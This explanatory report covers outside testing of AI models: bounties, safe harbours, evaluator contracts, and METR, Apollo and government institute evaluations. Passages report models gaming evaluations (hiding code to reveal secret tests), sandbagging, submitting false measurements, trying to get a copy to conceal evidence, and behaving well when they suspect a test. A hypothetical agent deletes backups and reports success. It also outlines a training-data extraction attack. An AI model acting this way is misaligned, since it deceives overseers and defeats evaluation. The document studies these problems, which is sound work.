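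The real programmes create similar incentives. Someone who can find both kinds of flaw has good reason to look for a security bug in ChatGPT, which can earn $100,000 before bonuses, rather than an agent problem, which earns at most $7,500. The universal jailbreak prizes draw effort to a small set of biology questions and reward a method that answers all of them. A method that answers only one question well may get a smaller award at the company's discretion, though one answer could be all an attacker needs. Prizes also leave most participants unpaid. Anthropic's public demonstration paid out $55,000, or about $15 for each hour people spent on it, while most of the GPT-4 testers interviewed by the Financial Times received $100 an hour.

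Some outside competitions reward jailbreaking, which OpenAI's public bounties exclude. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the company was offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading developers' models. However, the organisers of a contest, like those of a bounty, choose its targets and rules.

Anthropic's strictest published rules are those on secrecy. Participants may not describe a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after the problem is fixed, and they may not reveal the questions, details of the filters or the names of other participants. Anthropic can use and publish whatever they submit indefinitely. As with OpenAI's network, Anthropic can publish the number of working attacks found without revealing the attacks themselves, and it published that number for its 2025 demonstration.

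### The risks of testing without an invitation

Uninvited researchers have found some of the best-known flaws in AI models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a single word forever, would sometimes stop and output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They obtained thousands of such passages for about $200 in queries. They told OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing, as is common with software flaws.

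Several of those researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and having a large employer helps when a company objects to a researcher's work. The illustrator Reid Southen had no such protection. The image generator company Midjourney banned him after he showed that its product could produce images very close to frames from well-known films. Such a ban ends the research immediately, and the company doesn't have to go to court or give a reason.

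Companies' terms of service often forbid things that safety testers have to do, such as seeking harmful answers or trying to get around safeguards. Breaking the terms is mainly a contractual matter, but it could also expose American researchers to claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not prevent companies from suing, and it is unclear whether testing for racist answers or bad medical advice counts as security research.

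Copyright law creates another uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. An existing exemption protects good-faith research into security flaws, but researchers who study bias or other harmful behaviour cannot be sure that it covers them. Lawsuits against AI researchers have been rare, but a university lawyer may well advise a doctoral student who asks about these laws to choose a safer topic.

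### The proposal for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) called on major developers to make this promise in two parts. The legal part would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed the rules of a disclosure policy, such as respecting privacy and reporting flaws responsibly. The technical part would protect them from losing their accounts. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

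Many developers already had safe harbours for conventional security research. Longpre and colleagues objected that these often left out research on model behaviour and that some companies, including Anthropic and Meta, kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That discretion weakens the protection, because a company could withdraw it after reading the findings.

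The technical part is harder to deliver. A scientist testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison sends much the same messages as a poisoner, and the company's monitors see only the messages. If people could avoid a ban by claiming to be researchers, poisoners would do so too. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers, and that they offer a transparent process for appealing suspensions. Vetting would keep out most impostors and reduce the company's power to favour friendly researchers, but it would be less helpful to researchers without an institution behind them, such as Southen.

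OpenAI accepted part of the legal proposal in July 2024, when its bounty rules extended safe harbour to research on model behaviour that followed its policy, though the company refused to pay for most of that research. Anthropic gives accepted members of its safeguard bounty free access to a special version of its latest model for authorised red teaming. This solves much of the monitoring problem, since the company knows who is attacking and why. But members must first sign the NDA, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect people who remained free to publish.

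In January 2026 HackerOne, the platform that hosts Anthropic's bounties, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its clients can adopt. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. That promise covers evaluators to whom the company has given access, so an uninvited researcher still depends on the company's own policy.

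In 2024, American officials refused petitioners' request for a copyright exemption covering research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, decides which groups may bypass technical locks. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protecting this research, but the Register advised against the exemption that October, and the Librarian agreed. The Register accepted that the research was important but found too little evidence that section 1201 was holding researchers back. Their difficulties came mostly from the companies' terms and control over accounts, which a copyright exemption could not change. This reasoning was mildly reassuring about copyright law, but researchers still had no explicit protection, and the wider problem was left to Congress and other agencies.

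### Reporting flaws that several developers share

A safe harbour on its own could encourage researchers to publish jailbreaks rather than report them privately. In the invented example, it would remove the researcher's expected loss of $200 and make publishing the stalking jailbreak worth $800, while reporting it privately would still earn her nothing. She also needs somewhere to send the report and a reason to send it.

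*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by proposing a standard flaw report, which would include the system's version, how to reproduce the problem, which policy it breaks and whom it could harm. A common form would save researchers from learning each company's procedure and help staff sort serious reports from the rest. The paper also calls on developers to open disclosure programmes with a broad scope, modelled on bug bounties and protected by a safe harbour. Such a programme could accept the stalking jailbreak even if the company chose not to pay for it.

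Their remaining proposal was a shared centre that would pass each report to everyone it affects. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one often works on others, and many smaller firms build products on the same models. Currently, a researcher might report a flaw to OpenAI and never think to tell Google, or might spend a week looking for the right address at six companies. But the centre would hold a collection of unfixed flaws, so it would be an obvious target for hackers and would need strict rules about who could read which reports.

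Software security already has bodies that help companies deal with shared flaws, and one of them has begun to handle jailbreaks. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on products from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The center can therefore handle such reports, but it cannot ensure that each developer fixes the problem.

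In *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute considered how far software practice fits AI. They broadly favoured bounties for safeguard bypasses, which can keep people searching after a model's release and encourage them to responsibly report what they find. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, deal with basic weaknesses before inviting the public, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that a disclosure programme takes work to run and does not by itself make a system safe.

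AI differs most from software in how flaws are fixed. A software company can usually release a patch, announce that the bug is gone and let the researcher publish. An AI developer may block the reported prompt without fixing the underlying weakness, so there may be no clear date when publication becomes safe. The same prompt can also produce a refusal one day and a dangerous answer the next, which makes it difficult to prove that a flaw exists or that it has been fixed. Letting researchers publish after a fixed 90 days would therefore sometimes expose users to a working attack, but without a deadline a developer can keep an embarrassing flaw secret for years.

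Lawmakers have done little to settle these questions. A 2024 US Senate bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required federal agencies to adapt their vulnerability databases to AI, but Congress never passed it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, went further in March 2025, when they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement lets developers warn each other about a jailbreak, but it doesn't entitle the outside researcher who found it to know whether they did.

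## Evaluation groups under contract to the developers

Evaluation groups are usually better informed than bounty hunters. They test models under agreement with developers, often before release and with their own methods, and they can ask the developer's staff questions. In return, they sign contracts that give the developer a say in what they publish.

### The main groups

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies AI agents to judge whether their developers could lose control of them. It began as the team at ARC that tested early versions of GPT-4. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR conducted 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download, so METR did not need the developers'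 help.

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. These groups belong to a young field that supplements the developers' own safety teams, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. Developers tend to use several groups at once, each for a different risk. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections for Irregular's hacking tests and Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance.

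SecureBio tests models on biology, including practical virology. Its results show why testers ask for helpful-only models. In one report, SecureBio compared a pre-release checkpoint, a version of a new model saved during development, with older models on questions about human pathology and molecular biology. Two older models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but scored higher than the new checkpoint on those they answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have badly underestimated the older models' capabilities.

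### Three ways of working with OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's work with outside assessors into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing.

In an independent evaluation, a group applies its own methods to a particular ability or risk. For GPT-5, outside groups studied scheming, offensive hacking, the planning of laboratory work and long tasks that the model performed alone. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, some of its own results and, where needed, versions with fewer safeguards. In some cases it also agreed not to retain the testers' data, which helps them keep their questions private.

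In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks with a model and fill in a survey about how much it helped. OpenAI asked a panel to work through biological scenarios of their own with helpful-only versions of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The experts rated how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming because the experts were not trying to defeat the safeguards. The ratings reflect practical detail that a fixed set of questions would miss, but a virologist may struggle to guess where a beginner would get stuck.

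In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's tests without repeating them. OpenAI used this approach in 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, a model it planned to let anyone download and retrain. To estimate the worst others could do with the model, OpenAI retrained it on dangerous biology and hacking tasks. Few outside organisations had the equipment or skill to do the same, so OpenAI asked METR and others to critique its methods.

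METR (2025) read a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, then questioned the researchers. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, mattered to catastrophic risk and would take no more than 14 business days. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the model. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17, while METR counted eight adopted and another partly addressed.

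One urgent recommendation was to check ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts' scores on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on that test could decide whether OpenAI classed it as having "High" capability, its label for a serious level of danger. An early version of the test overstated models' performance, and OpenAI retested all the models on a corrected version.

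METR had less success when it asked what score would place a model in the High category. OpenAI first answered that it made a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not reveal them. METR could therefore improve the measurements without being able to check how OpenAI interpreted them.

### OpenAI's published contract terms

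In the same November 2025 post, OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its contracts with groups that test models before release. The excerpts evidently come from more than one agreement, because the tester is a "Supplier" in some passages and a "Researcher" in another. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which group signed which terms.

The publication clause lets the tester use its work for research and education on three conditions. The use must not be commercial or reveal confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and OpenAI must approve any publication or disclosure in writing beforehand. The tester either keeps the right to use its work or receives a licence back from OpenAI, which suggests that under some contracts OpenAI owns what the tester produces.

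For this purpose, confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models produce and anything the tester creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the proposed date of publication. The definition also covers individual versions and snapshots. A group that tests a model in July and wants to publish in September, after the launch, can argue that the released version is no longer confidential. But the public normally never gets the helpful-only version or the early snapshots, which often reveal the most about what a model can do, so findings from those remain confidential after the launch.

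A general confidentiality clause goes further and covers any information about OpenAI's business, finances, products and research that the tester obtains through the job. It also covers all the work the tester produces and the terms of the contract itself. Without OpenAI's agreement, a group that signed this clause could not lawfully have told the public what the contract said. The tester may use the information only to do the job. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the tester already had or that it lawfully received from someone else.

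Another excerpt has more generous terms. Most confidentiality duties end two years after the information is disclosed, although trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers may include findings in non-commercial publications if OpenAI approves them in writing or if they come from a version generally available to the public. A tester may also reveal what a law or court order requires, provided the tester tries to limit the disclosure, seeks confidential treatment and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

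The excerpts include no deadline for OpenAI to answer a request to publish and no exception for urgent danger. The full contracts may include them.

### A flaw found two weeks before launch

In a hypothetical case, six people working under terms like these are testing a new coding agent two weeks before its launch. In 3 of 20 trials, the agent deletes the user's backups when it runs short of disk space, then reports that the job went well. A chain of clinics is among the customers waiting to install it.

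On the first day, the group is allowed to tell the developer, and it can go to senior managers there if its usual contact seems unconcerned. It is not allowed to tell the clinics, a journalist or a rival developer whose agent might do the same. It needs the developer's written consent to tell a government institute, even one that is testing the same agent.

On the fifth day, the group sends the developer a draft report and asks for permission to publish it. The developer's lawyers are busy with the launch and promise to read the draft afterwards, but they have no deadline. The agent goes on sale on the fourteenth day, and the group still has no answer.

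After the launch, the group can publish non-commercial research on the public version without approval if it signed the more generous terms. But its 20 trials used an early snapshot, so it must repeat them on the version that customers bought. If the agent deletes backups again, the group can publish straight away, though the clinics may already have been using the agent for a week. If the developer has quietly fixed the flaw, the clinics are safe, but the group cannot reveal that the flaw existed. Under the stricter terms, the group may need written approval even for the new trials, because the developer can argue that they belong to the work it commissioned.

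Under the generous terms, the group may also discuss the original finding after two years, unless it contains a trade secret. By then few people are likely to be using that version. The contract makes an exception for disclosures that the law requires, so the group could speak sooner if a court ordered it to, but the exception would not cover a voluntary warning to a regulator. The group's best chance of protecting the clinics is to persuade the developer during the two weeks before launch.

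### How the right of review has worked

METR's reports give the clearest account of how OpenAI has used these powers. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) explained that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check for confidential information, not approve METR's views on safety, and it reported that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR considers such checks reasonable because they let developers share technical details they would otherwise withhold. But because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

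The review of gpt-oss led to one significant cut. METR had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, but removed the passage at OpenAI's request because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR kept its conclusions, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had responded. The passage dealt with the danger thresholds, the subject OpenAI had been least forthcoming about.

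METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In March 2026 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it doubted that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised them as tests. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low. An evaluation group can therefore publish criticism that a developer may not welcome, at least when the developer has published its own argument first.

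METR also restricts what its staff can say. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR warns them against confirming that it lacks access to something, because that is informative too. Any comment they make on a developer must rest on public information, and they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company can yet do a certain task. Developers would hardly trust a less careful group, but the policy means that some of the best-informed people outside the companies can say rather little about the developers.

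In early 2026, METR tried out terms that gave it more freedom. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about their own use and monitoring of AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report on all four. The companies decided which of their secrets could appear in the public report, but they had no right to approve it. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

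METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments very hard to shut down. Testing a single model before its release would not have answered this question, because the answer depends on how closely the companies watch their internal agents.

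METR was unusually frank about the weaknesses of the exercise. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and readers would not have known it had taken part. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without any notice to readers. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR explained that it relies on good working relationships with the companies. A formal right to publish is less useful to a group that needs the same companies to give it access again the next year.

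### Who pays the groups

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering some of the cost of using its models. It says that payment never depends on the results and that some groups decline it.

METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters include the UK institute. Developers do give METR "significant free tokens", which let it run their models without charge. These are valuable because an agent may consume millions of tokens on a single task. OpenAI would count the free tokens as compensation, whereas METR says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations.

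Turning down fees makes METR's work harder to finance. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has said that the group needs people who understand the latest safety research well enough to assess the developers' arguments. Many such people could work for the developers instead, so METR competes with very rich companies for staff.

Apollo has also received philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the risks of AI, recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for Apollo's general support, after an earlier one in June 2023. Apollo later announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can make profits but must also pursue a stated public purpose. It is now developing products to monitor and control coding agents and prioritizing companies at the forefront of building or using them, which makes the developers whose models it evaluates obvious potential customers.

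### How long testers get

The experts who tested GPT-4 had several months. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its newest models, and that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

OpenAI's reply reasonably defends running established tests faster, but it does not help a group that needs a new test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious problems. They seldom have time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat a test that went wrong. Rushed testers may miss an ability that the model has, or fail to notice that a faulty test exaggerated one.

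Anthropic, like OpenAI, has given external evaluators little time: about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests take up the developer's staff time and may delay a launch. The model may also change in the meantime, as GPT-4 did after ARC's tests.

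### How much testers can see

Time is most useful to testers who also have deeper access to a model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that developers, evaluators and regulators can at least describe an arrangement in the same terms.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal, such as a list of the safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
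| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain it on chosen data and see some internal signals, such as the probability it gives each possible word | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Examine and alter its internal workings in full | Comprehensive, such as complete internal test reports | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

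Testers can try only a tiny share of the prompts people might write, so a tester who can only send prompts may never find the wording that reveals a dangerous ability. Retraining the model can bring that ability out more reliably. But someone who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word can sometimes work out secret details of its design, and the more testers know, the more damaging a leak would be.

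Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these dangers with methods from other industries. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators work through a controlled interface. It can give them temporary accounts that close automatically. It can also record what they open and show them the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. A staff member can act as liaison to reduce the burden on everyone else. Some of the newer technical protections are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

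Hurel and colleagues examine the security risks of giving evaluators access. Their paper, which had Google's support, draws on three workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts. They identify seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the job has ended. They rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, and assign protective measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. Giving evaluators duties of their own is sensible, as Irregular's containment failure in July 2026 showed. A developer could cite the list to refuse access, but a refusal based on a particular risk with a known remedy is easier to dispute than a general appeal to security.

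The two papers use the same three levels but classify raw reasoning traces, the text a model writes for itself while working out an answer, differently. Charnock and colleagues treat them as a kind of black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues put them at the second level. A developer that promised "AL1 access" could therefore meet one paper's definition but not the other's.

OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read these traces in evaluations of its models since GPT-5. It has also answered METR's questions in confidence. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025, OpenAI told METR that it had not trained the model in ways that directly encouraged hiding bad reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR listed these assurances in its report and said it had not independently checked them, but its conclusion of low risk relied on them.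 The assurances are better than no information, but an auditor would normally want to see some of the evidence.

### What METR found about cheating

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete half the time. METR first pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to the agent, fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the rate is 50%. The professionals come to each task with little background knowledge. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and an experienced team member might be quicker.

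A model can raise its score by cheating, for example by looking for the hidden answers or exploiting a bug in the program that marks its work. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and this choice has mattered more with each of three OpenAI models.

| Model | Time horizon without credit for cheating | Time horizon with credit for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
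| GPT-5.4 | About 6 hours | About 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 11 hours | More than 270 hours |

For GPT-5.4, METR's staff found the problem by reviewing the model's apparent successes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the correction as an example of good practice, although the change more than halved the estimate of what the company's model could do.

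GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR decided that none of its three estimates was a robust measure of the model's abilities. It still concluded, based partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly ahead of others at software and research tasks. A reader who saw only the final score might have believed that AI agents could suddenly do several weeks of skilled work unaided.

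OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found the discovery of such open misbehaviour fairly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But METR worried that future models might appear to behave much better only because they had learned to avoid detection. It added that testing a model before release cannot settle whether such an improvement is real, since an outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

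### What Apollo found about awareness of testing

Apollo's results are similarly hard to interpret. In its test of GPT-5.5, it gave the model a reason to underperform deliberately, a behaviour known as sandbagging. The reason was information suggesting that a high score might lead the company to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. Judged by its answers alone, GPT-5.5 showed almost no sandbagging, scoring 100% in two versions of the test and 99.6% in another.

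Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in GPT-5.5's reasoning traces that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. These signs appeared in 52% of the samples in which the model had a reason to underperform, and in 0% of comparison samples without that incentive. Apollo therefore could not tell from this test whether GPT-5.5 was honest because it is generally honest or because it thought it was being watched.

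Earlier models had misbehaved more openly. Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 would sometimes submit false measurements to auditors, break an explicit promise not to use certain tools and underperform to avoid losing abilities, though it was deceptive less often than o3. This account was longer than the one Apollo had prepared for OpenAI's system card.

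Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. These figures presumably come from a different set of tests than the 52%. The drop is good news if the model suspected less often that it was being tested, but not if it only stopped writing its suspicions down. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison.

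Apollo has used this problem to argue for deeper access. It pointed out in May that the European code requires rigorous evaluations that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers (Apollo Research, 2026). Evaluators who see only a model's answers can hardly meet that standard if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

### What a report should state

These results show that a score can be nearly meaningless unless the reader knows how the tester obtained it. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI proposed that outside evaluators first state the claim they are testing, which might concern the most a model can do, whether its safeguards hold or how it compares with another model. Each kind of claim calls for a different setup. A fair comparison needs the same tools and budget for every model, while an estimate of maximum ability needs the best tools that a capable user would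 reasonably have.

The report should then describe the tasks, the model version tested, its safeguards and the software that lets it use tools and remember earlier steps. It should also give the budget, including time, cost and number of attempts. OpenAI cites a hacking test by the UK institute in which performance rose by up to 59% when the budget increased from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower limit on what the model could do.

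OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, broken tasks, deliberate underperformance and answers the model could have memorised or looked up. It wants them to give reasons for disqualifying any results and show how much difference that made. It would allow some of these details to be withheld for security or confidentiality.

These are good rules for describing a test, but OpenAI's list of details for future standards leaves out the relationship between the tester and the developer, including who paid, what was confidential under the contract, whether the developer could block publication and how many days the tester had. METR gives some of this information in the notes on independence that accompany its reports on OpenAI's models. In its GPT-5.6 report, METR discloses OpenAI's right of approval before presenting any results.

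Researchers and evaluators have proposed standards as well. STREAM is a checklist for the evaluations that developers describe in their own model reports. Its creators consulted experts from government, universities, civil society and the companies, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025). AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the features under test. METR says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to both. Under its own conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to remove conflicts and promises to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

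## The first government tests before release, 2023 to 2024

Evaluation groups like METR and Apollo depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Taxes fund government testers, who can use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, but they also need a developer's permission to test a model before its release. Britain and the United States set up institutes for this work around the time of a summit in November 2023. The two institutes published their first joint results a year later.

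### Bletchley and the two institutes

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised the UK "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023) also reported that he committed £100 million to an expert team, the Frontier AI Taskforce.

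Sunak then hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the second day he turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test advanced models before and after release for risks ranging from bias to humanity losing control of AI. The government wanted to stop developers "marking their own homework".

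The developers' agreement at the summit was vaguer than Sunak's June announcement. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the meeting, recorded their view that governments had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the most advanced models, both before and after deployment. A UK government press release described this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. But no company committed in the statement to hand over a particular model, to do so by a certain date or to postpone a launch if a test went badly. Journalists and MPs still treated it as an agreement to give the institute access before release, and the difference soon caused problems.

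After its 2023 executive order on AI, the Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised at the time of the summit that the US and UK institutes would work "in lockstep". In April 2024 they signed an agreement to make their testing compatible.

### Doubts about access

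By February 2024 the developers wanted to know how long the institute's tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault, according to a China Daily article relaying a Financial Times report. People close to the developers pointed out that no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of the tests, and urged the institute to work faster.

The institute acknowledged that it could not test every released model and would concentrate on the most advanced. Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, told the Guardian that a backlog could build up if the government tried to red-team everything. He wanted the institute to set standards that other governments and companies could test against.

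That same month the institute reported that it was already testing models before deployment, according to techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). Yet Computer Weekly reported in May that the House of Commons science and technology committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not get access to unreleased models. The committee's press notice, which Wired-Gov carried, mentioned only "some developers' models". According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

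The MPs repeated suggestions that developers had refused access, adding the words "if true", but did not establish that any had. Both accounts could be accurate if some developers gave access and others did not. UK AISI's first published results, which appeared that same month alongside its *Fourth progress report*, did not settle the question because they came from models that were already public. A clearer case followed in June, when the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and shared the results with the US institute.

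The British government still does not publish a list of developers that cooperate. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their newest models before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister's reply that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it is testing. The public therefore learns of a refusal only if a company admits it or somebody talks to the press. One such case became public in September 2026, when *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1.

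### Public money and voluntary access

UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By 2026 it listed over 100 technical staff, £66 million in government funding per financial year and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers.

Developers do not pay the institute, so it loses no income by reporting an unwelcome finding. But it could lose access to the next model, which it has no legal power to demand. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to give the institute a basis in statute. Nearly a year later, a minister still described its testing as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

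The institute also has personal ties to the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and other senior scientists came from leading developers. Their knowledge of how the companies build and test models helps them ask the right questions. A sceptic might worry that some of them will want to work for a developer again.

### The American agreements of August 2024

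On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These are written agreements to cooperate and are normally not binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The US institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

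FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the agreements went further than the general safety commitments 16 companies had made to the Biden administration. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the chance for the institute to test the company's models rigorously before wide deployment. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and either could apparently stop cooperating without breaking the law.

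Neither the government nor the companies published the memoranda. NIST's summary omits which models count as major, how long the institute can test one before launch and which versions it receives. It also omits what the institute's staff must keep secret and whether a company can read or block their reports. OpenAI later published excerpts from its contracts with private testers, so outsiders know more about those terms than about the institute's. The US government has since renegotiated both agreements.

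### How the UK institute planned its tests

In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described three tiers of model testing. Quick tests come first, and worrying or surprising results lead to slower ones. The institute said the tiers represented its ideal and were still a work in progress.

| Tier | What staff do | When they do it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
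| 1, light | Run automated tests across many areas | As a first check | A few days for the tests; one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Adjust prompts by hand, develop new attacks, bring in some expert red teamers | When tier 1 suggests a relevant jump in ability | One to two weeks for the tests |
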